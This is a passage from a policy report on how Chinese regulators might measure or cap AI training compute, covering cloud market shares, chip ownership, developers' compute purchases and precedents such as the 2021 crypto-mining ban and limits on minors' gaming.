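| MIIT's survey for 2024 | Industry commission | Facilities above 100 standard racks |
| Three-agency survey of 2025 | Industry commission | Chips, computing power, occupancy, investment, energy |
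| City compute platforms | Data bureau and telecom regulator | Type and scale of suppliers' resources |
| Industry nodes | Industry commission and telecom regulator | Resources with standard identifiers |
| Energy inspections | Industry commission | Energy use and efficiency |

Other cities divide the work differently. In Chongqing, the big data bureau and the development and reform commission are responsible for connecting the regional compute platform to others in the country. Nationally, the planning commission and the data administration have their own interest in where computing centres go, which is presumably why they joined MIIT for the 2025 survey instead of relying on the survey MIIT had just carried out.

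Because the lists overlap, officials can compare a company's answers in one with its answers in another, but the overlap also makes the data harder to combine. The surveys refer to different dates, the platforms cover only suppliers that have joined, and the same building may be listed under its owner's name in one place and its operator's in another. The standard identifiers could help match the entries if every agency used them, but MIIT designed them for public resources.

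Energy inspections are the least obvious source of data and cover some facilities that the voluntary schemes may miss. Shanghai's *关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026) applies one of its checks to computing facilities above 800 standard racks, or 2 megawatts, enough for about 1,600 H100s. Its inspection list includes a Tencent AI computing centre, alongside steelworks and oil refineries. Because the rules depend on energy use, they also apply to companies that don't rent out their chips. The inspectors check how efficiently a site uses electricity and have no reason to ask which models its owner is training.

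## How much of China's AI training runs on the large licensed clouds?

Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent together earn between half and three-quarters of China's AI cloud revenue, but the chips they rent out probably handle a much smaller share of the country's AI training. All four also train their own models on chips they keep for themselves, and other developers own clusters, rent from smaller suppliers or train abroad. There seems to be no published breakdown of training across these sources. A rough calculation from revenue and usage suggests that AI clouds of all sizes rented out between a fifth and a half of the country's AI capacity in 2025, for training and inference combined.

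### Three estimates of the AI cloud market

The research firms Omdia, Frost & Sullivan and IDC have estimated the size of China's AI cloud market in 2025 and the shares of the leading companies. A dash means the research firm's published ranking doesn't extend to that company.

| | Omdia | Frost & Sullivan | IDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market size | 56.7 billion yuan | 59.6 billion yuan | 68.4 billion yuan |
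| Alibaba | 38.1% | 40.1% | 29.7% |
| ByteDance (Volcano Engine) | 20.4% | 13.4% | 14.7% |
| Baidu | 9.4% | 16.6% | 8.2% |
| Tencent | 6.3% | – | – |
| China Telecom (Tianyi) | 5.9% | – | – |
| Huawei | – | – | 7.9% |
| SenseTime | – | 7.1% | – |

The Frost & Sullivan figures come from IT168's *沙利文全栈AI云服务报告* (2026) and the IDC figures from Securities Times' *IDC：2025年中国AI云市场规模达到684亿元*.

Omdia, Frost & Sullivan and IDC all put Alibaba first by a wide margin. Omdia estimates that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent together have 74% of the market. Frost & Sullivan and IDC give no figure for Tencent, but its share must be smaller than that of the last company each lists. That puts the four companies' combined share at 70% to 77% in Frost & Sullivan's estimate and only 53% to 61% in IDC's.

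### Why the rankings differ

When the market-share estimates are converted into revenue, the research firms' figures for Alibaba are fairly close, at 21.6 billion yuan from Omdia, 23.9 billion from Frost & Sullivan and 20.3 billion from IDC. The firms disagree more about Baidu, with 5.3 billion from Omdia and 5.6 billion from IDC but 9.9 billion from Frost & Sullivan. Their figures for Volcano Engine range from 8.0 to 11.6 billion.

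Part of the explanation is what each firm counts. Omdia divides the market into three parts, according to Sina's *中国AI云市场阿里云占比38.1%稳居第一！* (2026). The largest, at 39.2 billion yuan, is AI infrastructure, the chips, storage and networks that customers rent for AI work. Services for producing models, such as fine-tuning tools, bring in 13.2 billion, and ready-made models that customers call over the internet bring in 4.3 billion.

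Frost & Sullivan measures "full-stack" AI cloud services, which cover infrastructure, development platforms and models. It also compares cloud companies with AI developers such as SenseTime. Baidu may do better on this measure because it sells a lot of platform services, though the published summary doesn't break down Baidu's revenue.

Market estimates with the same label can also cover different things. CAICT puts China's "model as a service" market at about 5 billion yuan in 2025. Omdia puts it at 17.5 billion because it includes services for producing models. Without those services, Omdia's figure would be close to CAICT's.

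Alibaba promotes its share of revenue, while Volcano Engine promotes the number of calls to its models, as 象先志's *阿里云与火山重分汽车云* (2026) describes. This may be because Alibaba is weaker in ready-made models than in other parts of the market. According to Omdia, it has 38.6% of AI infrastructure and 42.3% of the services for producing models, which leaves less than a billion yuan of its revenue for ready-made models, or about a fifth of that part of the market. The infrastructure ranking is more relevant to metering training, since model calls are inference.

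It isn't clear who paid for the three studies. Alibaba Cloud wrote the announcement of Omdia's results that Sina carried. About half of IT168's article on Frost & Sullivan's study is about Alibaba's chips, models and services. Companies often commission industry reports from Frost & Sullivan, but IT168 doesn't say whether anyone commissioned this one. Securities Times reported IDC's figures in a short news item without naming a client. Alibaba had an interest in publicising the Omdia and Frost & Sullivan studies, which both give it a larger share than IDC's does. Still, the three firms' estimates of Alibaba's revenue are close enough to leave little doubt that it leads the market.

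The rankings also go out of date quickly. Frost & Sullivan put China's full-stack AI cloud services market at 58.1 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, up 124% from a year earlier, according to JRJ's *机构：阿里云占中国全栈AI云服务市场份额42%* (2026). Alibaba's share rose to 42%, and Volcano Engine overtook Baidu for second place. Alibaba therefore earned slightly more in those six months than in all of 2025.

### How many companies would a regulator have to deal with?

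Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares. It is 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for a market of many tiny companies. For Omdia's top five:

38.1² + 20.4² + 9.4² + 6.3² + 5.9² ≈ 2,030

The remaining companies together have 19.9%, and none can have more than 5.9%, so they add at most about 110 points to the index. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives about five, which is the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration.

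| Estimate | Companies named | Index from those companies | Highest possible index | Equal-sized companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia | 5 | 2,030 | 2,140 | About 5 |
| Frost & Sullivan | 4 | 2,110 | 2,270 | 4 to 5 |
| IDC | 4 | 1,230 | 1,540 | 6 to 8 |

American competition authorities have treated a market with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 1,800 as highly concentrated since they revised their merger guidelines in 2023. By that standard, China's AI cloud market is highly concentrated on Omdia's and Frost & Sullivan's figures but not on IDC's.

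On Omdia's figures, a regulator could cover 80% of AI cloud revenue by collecting usage records from five companies, a manageable number and probably far fewer than hold a data centre licence. The other 20% came to about 11.3 billion yuan in 2025. The 10²⁵ FLOP job in the earlier example takes 7 million H100 hours, which would cost about 100 million yuan at an assumed $2 an hour, so the smaller providers' revenue would pay for more than a hundred such jobs. Covering most of the market is therefore good enough for statistics, but a cap would have to apply to every provider with a big enough cluster, however small its market share.

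MIIT would also have to choose the right five companies. If it started with the biggest general cloud companies, it would miss some of the most important sellers of AI compute. CAICT lists Alibaba, China Telecom's Tianyi, China Mobile, Huawei and Tencent as the leaders in public cloud infrastructure overall. That list leaves out Volcano Engine and Baidu, which Omdia ranks second and third in AI cloud. Huawei had 17% of all cloud spending in China in the last quarter of 2025, according to Omdia figures in Compare the Cloud's *China's cloud market hits $14.7bn quarter as AI demand broadens*, but it is outside Omdia's top five for AI.

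Compare the Cloud also reports that sales through partners made up 25% of cloud revenue in that quarter and that Omdia expects this share to rise. The figure covers all cloud services and doesn't separate resellers from agents who only find customers, so 25% is best read as an upper limit on resellers' share.

The market also looks much less concentrated under a broader definition. Securities Daily's figure of over 130 billion yuan for AI computing services is more than twice Omdia's total. If that figure includes everything Omdia counts, Omdia's top five have about 35% of the broader market, and their contribution to the index falls from 2,030 to about 390. The difference between the two totals may come from compute lessors, telecom operators and publicly funded centres, or from a looser definition.

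### From revenue to compute

Revenue is a poor guide to how much compute each company provides. Prices vary with the type of chip and the length of the contract, and a company that sells more software earns more from the same hardware. Revenue can also grow without new chips. 象先志 notes that rental prices for AI chips were rising in the first half of 2026, so part of that period's growth came from price increases.

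Revenue can be used to estimate roughly how many chips were rented. Omdia's figure of 39.2 billion yuan in AI infrastructure revenue is about $5.4 billion. At $2 per card-hour, that would pay for 2.7 billion card-hours, or about 310,000 chips running all year. China's official AI capacity in June 2025 was 788 EFLOPS, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. On these assumptions, customers rented about 39% of the country's AI capacity from clouds. The share would be 52% at $1.50 per card-hour and 26% at $3. These estimates are probably somewhat high, because part of the revenue pays for storage and networks.

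The official usage figure, 1.407 billion card-hours by December 2025, gives a lower estimate. If customers used all of those hours within a year, they kept about 160,000 chips running constantly. Even if every chip were as fast as an H100, together they would make up only a fifth of national capacity. Dividing Omdia's infrastructure revenue by the card-hours gives about 28 yuan ($4) per hour, while Securities Daily's market figure gives 92 yuan. The Omdia result is closer to market prices, which suggests that the official count covers roughly the same business as Omdia's figure.

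Omdia's top five have 80% of the whole AI cloud market. If they have the same share of rented AI infrastructure, they rented out between 16% and 42% of China's AI capacity. Their share of training would be the same only if rented chips were as busy as other chips and spent as much of their working time on training. There is little evidence on either point. Many cloud customers rent chips to run chatbots and other finished models, which would lower the five's share of training, but chips in some publicly funded centres sit idle, which would raise it.

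Much of the training on these clouds is for systems other than language models. Chinese carmakers rent chips to train self-driving software. The car industry spent 8.34 billion yuan on public cloud infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures cited by 象先志, though that total includes ordinary computing and data storage. Alibaba had 45.1% of that market, and Alibaba and Volcano Engine together had more than 60%.

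The carmakers also show how one developer's training can be spread over several suppliers. IDC noted in 2024 that they were cutting back to two or three cloud suppliers each. One of them, Li Auto, was working with Volcano Engine, Alibaba and Baidu simultaneously that year.

### What the large providers use themselves

Market-share estimates cover sales to customers, so they leave out the compute that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu use to develop their own models. These companies are among China's biggest AI developers.

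ByteDance is the clearest case. Volcano Engine's AI cloud revenue in 2025 was about 11.6 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) by Omdia's estimate. ByteDance's capital spending that year was roughly $25 billion, and it was considering spending up to $70 billion on AI data centres and chips in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that AESOP Academy (2026) summarises. Its capital spending in 2025 was about fifteen times its AI cloud revenue. The comparison is imperfect because data centres last for years and some of ByteDance's are abroad. But a company building mainly for cloud customers would be unlikely to spend so much more than those customers pay it, so most of the capacity must be for ByteDance's own use in recommending videos, placing advertisements, running its Doubao chatbot and training new models.

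There are no comparable figures for how Alibaba divides its chips between customers and its Qwen models, or how Tencent and Baidu divide theirs. Alibaba Cloud advertises clusters of 10,000 chips for both training and inference, so outside customers can rent enough to train a large model. Alibaba can also move chips between its own work and its customers' as demand changes, so any fixed percentage would soon be out of date.

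Regulators already license the big companies as cloud providers, but the licence doesn't cover the companies' own training. If the state metered only rented compute, it would learn more about these companies' customers, who are often their smaller competitors, than about the companies themselves.

### Who owns the chips?

If ownership records were complete, a regulator could start from the chips instead of the cloud contracts. The best public source, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, is not detailed enough for this. It estimates how many chips the large American companies have, based on chipmakers' sales, company accounts and analysts' reports. For China it gives only a national total, without separate figures for Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others.

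Epoch AI tracks chips by owner, so it attributes rented chips to the cloud company rather than the developer using them. An ownership table for China would show that Alibaba has many chips, but not whether they were training Qwen, training a customer's model or answering questions. Epoch AI's newer estimates, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), cover use, but only for five developers worldwide.

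Other evidence suggests a few companies bought much of the hardware. Nvidia legally delivered about one million AI chips to China in 2024, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent placed large orders for the Nvidia chips. Nvidia's share of China's AI server supply has since fallen to 55% in 2025, with Chinese chipmakers supplying 41%, according to IDC figures in eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*. Nvidia's sales records would therefore give an increasingly incomplete picture of who owns AI compute in China.

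The estimates also have gaps. Epoch AI does not include smuggled chips in its figures for China, though it thinks tens of thousands probably entered the country in 2024. DeepSeek has never published a full count of its chips, and outside estimates vary widely.

DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia chips before large language models became popular. A cloud provider's records would cover only the extra capacity, if any, that such a company rented.

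### Telecom operators and local governments

China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom also rent out AI compute. Omdia puts the share of China Telecom's Tianyi cloud at 5.9% of the AI cloud market, or about 3.3 billion yuan. This probably understates the company's role, because it also connects other owners' computing centres through a platform called Xirang. CAICT reports that Xirang had connected more than 77 EFLOPS of computing power. That figure may include ordinary processors, but if it is all AI capacity, it comes to about 3.5% of the national total in mid-2026.

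The operators are state-owned and have long been regulated as telecom companies, so the authorities should have little trouble getting information from them. But their provincial branches also win contracts. In September 2026 the carmaker Voyah spent about 82.5 million yuan on capacity for an AI computing pool, buying it from Tencent Cloud and the Hubei branches of all three operators. Voyah's usage records would therefore be spread over four suppliers.

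Local governments have also paid for AI computing centres, often to attract companies to their area. Chongqing's target of 100 EFLOPS by 2027, for example, equals about 4.6% of China's capacity in mid-2026. It isn't clear how much of these centres' capacity the market studies include. Sales through a large cloud company may be counted in that company's revenue, while direct rentals to local universities and start-ups probably aren't.

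Many local centres are probably too small for the largest training jobs, but they could handle the fine-tuning jobs described at the start, which used 8 to 192 chips.

### Compute lessors

Many of the compute lessors came from other industries. Lettall Electronics (利通电子) used to make mainly metal parts for televisions, and Sharetronic (协创数据) makes storage and smart devices. Wang Yiming (2026), in *算力租赁加速集中 头部企业步入业绩兑现期*, names both among the leading independent lessors, along with 盈峰环境 and 宏景科技.

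The business has grown quickly. Lettall's net profit rose more than tenfold to 293 million yuan in 2025, on revenue of 3.31 billion yuan, and it made almost as much profit in the first quarter of 2026. Sharetronic's revenue nearly tripled to 6.09 billion yuan in that quarter, and its profit more than quadrupled to 750 million.

These revenues don't show how much compute the companies lease out, because both also sell hardware. If Lettall had earned all its 2025 revenue from leasing, it would have been about as big as China Telecom's AI cloud business. Much of Sharetronic's first-quarter revenue probably comes from selling devices and servers. If it all came from leasing, Sharetronic would be one of the largest AI compute suppliers in the country.

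Wang cites a forecast that the five largest suppliers will have more than 60% of the compute rental market in 2026. That market includes both the big clouds and the independent lessors. A 60% share would be well below the 80% of the AI cloud market held by Omdia's top five, which is consistent with the lessors adding substantial business that Omdia doesn't count.

Some of the lessors' customers are the big technology companies. An industry insider told Wang that these companies generally both build their own AI data centres and lease compute. Lettall warned investors in April 2026 that it depends on a small number of customers and that a default by one of them could seriously hurt its results. Lettall doesn't name those customers in the warning.

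Whether a regulator can trace the use of leased servers through cloud bills depends on who leases them. If a cloud company leases servers and rents them to a developer, the same chips produce revenue for both the lessor and the cloud, and the cloud's bill shows who used them. If ByteDance or another large developer leases the servers for its own training, the chips may not appear in any cloud bill. A regulator would then have to ask the lessor, which may not need a telecom licence.

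### Training outside China

Some of the largest Chinese training jobs may run entirely outside China. eWeek cites Financial Times reporting that Alibaba and ByteDance used data centres in Southeast Asia with Nvidia chips to train Qwen and Doubao. The reports don't establish how much of each company's training took place there.

Nobody outside the companies seems to know the total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that researchers have a fairly good idea of how many chips China makes and buys, but not of how much compute its companies rent from foreign clouds. The providers do not publish this figure or, apparently, give it to the US government.

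Chinese companies could be renting a very large amount of compute abroad. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, has identified ByteDance as the biggest customer of the American cloud company Oracle. The largest cluster ByteDance rents from Oracle, in Southeast Asia, may have reached the equivalent of 250,000 Nvidia B300 chips in summer 2026. A B300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so this would equal over 500,000 H100s, or nearly a quarter of all AI capacity inside China at the time. The number is a rough forecast, and ByteDance presumably uses part of the cluster to serve customers abroad. Even so, this one site could have about as much capacity as a large cloud company rents out in China.

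American policy will affect how long Chinese companies keep training abroad. In *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, the venture capital firm Wing describes a US rule of 31 May 2026 that requires a licence for chip sales to any buyer with a Chinese parent company, and concludes that the rule closed off offshore compute. That conclusion may be too strong, because the rule as Wing describes it concerns companies that buy chips, and its effect on companies that rent them from a foreign owner is less clear. If the United States also restricted rentals, more training would probably move back to China, where the authorities could see more of it.

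Chinese telecom licences and billing rules don't apply to a foreign cloud's data centre. The Chinese authorities could still ask ByteDance or Alibaba about their training abroad, because both companies are based in China, but would have no local provider's records to check the answers against.

### What MiniMax and Zhipu spend

The best evidence about rented training comes from MiniMax and Zhipu, two developers that listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish their accounts. MiniMax, based in Shanghai, makes language and video models, and Zhipu, based in Beijing, makes the GLM language models.

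MiniMax has no training clusters of its own, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, which is based on both companies' prospectuses. MiniMax's balance sheet supports this. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists total non-current assets of $81 million, which would include any servers. Some of that is long-term financial investments, but even the full sum would buy only about 2,700 high-end chips at around $30,000 each.

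MiniMax spent $252.8 million on research and development in 2025, a third more than in 2024, and attributes the increase mainly to cloud services for training. Spending rose to $296.9 million in the first half of 2026 alone, again mainly for that reason, according to MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

Alibaba indirectly owns about 11% of MiniMax, so Hong Kong's rules on deals with major shareholders require MiniMax to disclose what it buys from Alibaba Cloud. The amounts appear in MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026).

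| Period | Purchases from Alibaba Cloud | Research and development spending | Purchases as a share of that spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10.0 million | $189.0 million | 5% |
| 2025 | $75.9 million | $252.8 million | 30% |
| First half of 2026 | $75.6 million | $296.9 million | 25% |

The purchases also cover inference and other cloud services, so the percentages don't give Alibaba's exact share of MiniMax's training. But they do show that Alibaba was not the main supplier. MiniMax's total staff costs were $68.9 million in the first half of 2026, so at least $228 million of its research spending went on something other than pay. Its $75.6 million of purchases from Alibaba is only a third of that. If most of the rest went on training compute, as MiniMax's explanation suggests, other providers supplied most of that compute.

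ChinaTalk identifies eight of MiniMax's cloud suppliers over the years. Five are Chinese, two are based in Singapore, and one is incorporated in both places. Chinese cloud records might therefore not cover all of a developer's training, even if it rents all its compute.

MiniMax also changes suppliers quickly. It bought more than seven times as much from Alibaba Cloud in 2025 as in 2024. MiniMax said in its draft prospectus that it had compared several cloud providers and chosen to buy more from Alibaba because of its prices, technical compatibility and reliability. In August 2026 it asked shareholders to raise the limit on its Alibaba Cloud purchases for that year from $115 million to $300 million, and to allow $500 million by 2028. A regulator that asked only Alibaba Cloud about MiniMax would have seen very little of its compute in 2024 and would see far more in 2026.

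These disclosures are more specific than anything MIIT is known to collect nationally about a named developer. MiniMax makes them only because it is a listed company and Alibaba is one of its major shareholders. It doesn't have to give the same details for suppliers that own none of its shares.

Zhipu is a less clear case. In 2022 and 2023 it made some of its largest purchases from computing hardware suppliers, which suggests that it owned some chips. By 2025 its five biggest suppliers were all cloud companies. ChinaTalk reports that all the cloud suppliers Zhipu disclosed were Chinese and that they changed from year to year.

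Compute is a large part of Zhipu's costs. The company lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 because of rising development costs, especially for computing power, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). Its full-year revenue was 724 million yuan and its adjusted loss was 3.18 billion, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). Zhipu and MiniMax have both raised their model prices because demand was strong and their computing capacity was limited.

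The big cloud companies also have a financial interest in their customers. Tencent has invested in all five leading independent developers and Alibaba in three, according to WireScreen's *China and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A metering scheme based on cloud records would therefore rely on companies that supply these developers, own part of them and compete with them. The developers might reasonably worry about what a competitor could learn from more detailed monitoring, and the state would have reason to check the records independently.

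### Where the main developers train

Of the ten developers in the table, only MiniMax can be classified with confidence, because its accounts and prospectus agree. The table classifies several others based on the kind of business they run. Bills from outside suppliers would probably record most of the training for only three of the ten: MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot.

| Developer and models | Rented, owned or mixed | Evidence |
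|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Mostly owned, with some training abroad | Runs China's largest AI cloud; eWeek relays reports of training in Southeast Asia |
| ByteDance (Doubao) | Mixed | Invested about $25 billion in 2025, according to AESOP Academy; reported training in Southeast Asia |
| Tencent (Hunyuan) | Probably mostly owned | Runs its own cloud; Epoch AI notes large orders for Nvidia chips |
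| Baidu (Ernie) | Probably mostly owned | Runs its own AI cloud; no published split between its own use and customers' |
| DeepSeek | Probably mostly owned | High-Flyer built its own cluster; no full count of chips |
| China Telecom (TeleChat) | Probably owned | Runs its own cloud and trained on thousands of Huawei chips |
| Meituan (LongCat) | Unclear | Its technical report gives the size of the cluster but not the owner |
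| Zhipu (GLM) | Mostly rented | ChinaTalk found that its top five suppliers in 2025 were all clouds; earlier hardware purchases |
| MiniMax | Rented | No training clusters of its own; several cloud suppliers, some in Singapore |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | Probably mostly rented | Weak evidence: an independent start-up without a cloud business, and no published accounts |

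## Has Beijing controlled other activities through licensed companies and real names?

China has no cap on AI training and so no record of enforcing one, but it does have a record with other rules that relied on companies to police their customers or report what they knew to the authorities. In 2021 Beijing banned cryptocurrency mining, cut children's online gaming to a few hours a week and suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company hadn't promptly reported a software flaw.

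### The ban on cryptocurrency mining

The mining ban is the closest precedent because it restricted what people could do with computing power. Bitcoin miners run machines that guess the solution to a mathematical puzzle, and the first to find it earns new coins. A miner's chance of winning depends on its share of the total hashrate, the number of guesses made per second, so miners fill warehouses with specialised machines wherever electricity is cheap. In China they set up in places such as Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang and Sichuan, and some local governments attracted them with tax breaks and low power prices.

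A State Council committee announced a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining in May 2021. In June, Sichuan ordered its mines to close. Ye and Feng, writing in the South China Morning Post, described the order as a reversal of the province's lenient stance. On 3 September, the National Development and Reform Commission and ten other central agencies banned new mining projects in a notice and told the provinces to phase out existing ones.

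The notice relied more on electricity than on telecom licences. It banned power supplies to illegal mines and added 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour to the price for mines that were still closing down. Provinces could add more. Inner Mongolia added 1 yuan and Sichuan 2 yuan, when businesses there normally paid 0.6 to 0.8 yuan in total. Banks had to stop lending to miners and recover existing loans. Courts then refused to enforce mining contracts, and one court rejected a company's claim for 5.3 million yuan in mining income because it held the contract void. Beijing did this without a new law, through a notice that ranks below even ministerial rules.

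Beijing also gave local officials a reason to cooperate. According to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021), the ban on new mining projects became one of the criteria for assessing how well local governments save energy.

The Block's *China's escalated crypto mining crackdown sparks a new round* (2021) describes how officials searched for hidden crypto mines by looking for abnormal electricity use and tracing internet addresses. In Jiangsu, the provincial communications administration traced addresses by looking for traffic to mining pools, which combine many miners' machines and share out the rewards. It found 4,502 addresses taking part, according to *Jiangsu China Campaigns Against Crypto Mining* (2021), a blog post about the administration's announcement.

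The administration put the miners' electricity use at 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of about 11 megawatts. That is enough to run about 8,700 H100s, though the miners' use was spread over thousands of addresses. The figure is doubtful, because even old Bitcoin machines could produce the hashrate in the same announcement with about a tenth of the electricity, although some of the miners may have been producing other currencies. Still, a telecom regulator found a forbidden use of computing power from network traffic alone. AI training would be harder to find this way, because a training job exchanges little data with the outside internet, while a mine has to keep contacting its pool.

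Zhejiang and Jiangsu found hundreds of crypto miners using electricity at public institutions, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (2021). In November the planning commission was still warning state-owned companies to stop mining and considering higher power prices for those that didn't, according to Bloomberg's *China Warns State Firms on Crypto Mining, Mulls Punitive Steps*.

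### Shanghai's pledge for data centres

The campaign most resembled a rule on rented AI compute in June 2022, when Shanghai's industry and planning commissions wrote to every company running a data centre in the city. Each company had to check its own sites immediately, including what its customers were doing, and stop any mining it found. It then had to return a signed pledge by 25 June, less than three weeks after the date of the notice.

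The company pledged to take technical measures to prevent customers from mining, to accept routine inspections, and to let the city publish its compliance record. A company that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on its public credit record.

Shanghai used a two-page notice and a form to make data centre companies responsible for mining on their customers' servers. This goes further than the real-name rules, which don't require a provider to ask what a customer's servers are for. But the city relied mainly on the companies' own statements. The notice doesn't tell them how to detect mining or require them to name the customers they catch.

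### How much mining stopped?

The best-known estimates of China's share of Bitcoin mining come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a University of Cambridge research centre. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reported that the share had effectively fallen to zero by August 2021. The centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) then reported that China had suddenly returned to second place in the world.

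The main source for recent years is Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor. Its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China's share of global hashrate at 14.1% in the last quarter of 2025, and Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) put it at 12.2% in the third quarter of 2026. The data company CryptoQuant estimated a higher share, 15% to 20%, according to a Reuters report that Channels Television carried as *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025).

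| Period | China's share of Bitcoin mining | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Cambridge |
| April 2021 | 46% | Cambridge |
| July and August 2021 | About 0% | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| Late 2025 | 14.1%, or 15–20% | Hashrate Index, CryptoQuant |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | Hashrate Index |

The decline in China's share before April 2021 had little to do with the ban. Rauchs noted that the share was already falling sharply before the crackdown in June.

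Cambridge's estimate of zero is almost certainly wrong. Its estimates came from a few mining pools, which reported where their members' internet addresses appeared to be. Miners can hide their location, and after the ban those in China had a strong reason to. Cambridge doubted that miners could have rebuilt a fifth of the world's capacity in one month, and thought it more likely that many had never stopped. Its data also showed sizeable shares in Germany and Ireland, although Cambridge knew of no meaningful mining in either country.

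The total hashrate is much more reliable, because anyone can estimate it from how quickly the network solves its puzzles. It dropped by 38% in June 2021. If China had 46% of the network just before the ban and the whole drop was Chinese, miners with about 8% of the old total kept going, or 13% of the smaller network that remained. This is a rough estimate, since China's share may have fallen further between April and June. But it shows that the ban shut down most Chinese mining within weeks, at least for a time. AI training has no such public total, so outsiders couldn't check in the same way whether a cap was working.

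China's Bitcoin mining can also grow while its share of the world total falls. By Cambridge's figures, China had about 40 exahashes per second in January 2022 (an exahash is a billion billion guesses). Philpot puts it at about 115 in 2026, nearly three times as much. Newer machines make far more guesses per kilowatt-hour, so electricity use probably grew much less. The two estimates also use different methods. Hashrate Index combines pool data with machine sales and the software that miners install, according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), so its estimate depends less on internet addresses.

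Cambridge's newer research doesn't help much with China. The research relies largely on a survey of mining companies with a little more than half of the world's hashrate, according to The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026). Companies breaking the law are unlikely to fill in the survey.

### Xinjiang in December 2025

More than four years after the ban, officials were still closing mines, some of them very large. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that power cuts on 14 and 15 December 2025 took about 400,000 machines in Xinjiang offline and the global hashrate fell by about 10% in a day. If each machine drew 3 kilowatts, together they used 1.2 gigawatts, enough to power almost a million H100s.

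Coinlive is a weak source, and later data suggest a smaller lasting effect. A 10% fall would be about 100 exahashes per second. Hashrate Index's figure for China fell by only about 20 exahashes per second between late 2025 and early 2026, when China's share was 11.7% according to ForkLog (2026). Either many machines came back on or the first reports were exaggerated. Philpot attributes China's continuing decline to enforcement in Xinjiang, though low Bitcoin prices were making miners in many countries switch off machines.

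Local officials or power suppliers seem more likely to have tolerated the mines than to have missed them, even if the real number was much smaller. A power company would notice hundreds of megawatts of machines. Coinlive also says that the planning commission had written to many of the mines earlier that month asking them to report on their mining, so officials apparently knew where they were.

In February 2026 eight central agencies issued a notice on virtual currencies with the State Council's approval. MIIT was one of the eight, according to Conventus Law. *中国境内虚拟货币监管新规 42 号文的解读与思考* (Liao and Xia, 2026) says the notice repeats the existing policy on mining, which is to find and close old projects and ban new ones.

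### Limits on children's gaming

The gaming rules tie a usage limit to a verified identity, which a cap on rented compute would also have to do. PocketGamer.biz reports that from November 2019, people under 18 could play online games for 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays. They could not play between 10 pm and 8 am. Since September 2021 they have been allowed to play only from 8 to 9 pm on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, according to TechSpot. This cut the limit in a week without a public holiday from ten and a half hours to three.

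The National Press and Publication Administration, which also licenses games, made every online game connect to a national identity system. Game companies send the system each player's name and ID number to be checked, and report when players log in and out. China therefore has a central record of usage across game companies, but no such record of card-hours.

The 2021 rule is also easier for companies to apply. Under the older daily limit, a company that knows only how long children play its own games can't tell whether a child has already used the 90 minutes in another company's game. With a fixed hour, each company only has to keep minors out the rest of the time. A limit on the total FLOP in a training job is more like the daily limit, because a regulator would have to add up usage across suppliers.

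The largest independent study, *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, Nature Human Behaviour, 2023), analysed more than 7 billion hours of play and found no sign that the 2019 limit reduced heavy gaming. An account was 1.14 times more likely to play heavily in any given week after the rule took effect. The researchers didn't interpret this as a real increase because they had decided before seeing the data that anything less than a doubling or halving was too small to matter. A check on the stricter 2021 rules didn't change their conclusion.

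This is weaker evidence about children than it first appears. The data covered more than two billion accounts, according to the University of York's *Effectiveness of video gameplay restrictions questioned in new study* (2023). China has about 1.4 billion people, roughly 300 million of them under 18, so most of the accounts must belong to adults or to people with several accounts. If minors did less than half of all heavy gaming, the rule could have stopped every one of them from gaming heavily without halving the total. A rise among adults could also have hidden a smaller drop among children.

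In contrast, *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2025), which studied adolescents themselves, found that most complied with the 2021 limit and that gaming time fell among all players, not just the heaviest. Such studies often rely on self-reports, and some adolescents may not admit to breaking a rule. Both studies could still be right, since the 2021 limit was much stricter and the national identity system was in full use by then.

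Real-name checks can verify who owns an account without showing who is using it. A gaming system can confirm that an account belongs to a 45-year-old, but the person playing may be that adult's child. Similarly, a cloud provider can verify a company without knowing who else uses its cluster.

### Alibaba Cloud and the Log4j flaw

MIIT can't always rely on a large provider to report to it, as the Log4j case shows. Log4j is free software that a huge number of programs use to keep logs. In November 2021 an Alibaba Cloud engineer found a flaw in it that let attackers take control of servers. Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j, but MIIT learned of the flaw from a third party, according to Data Center Dynamics.

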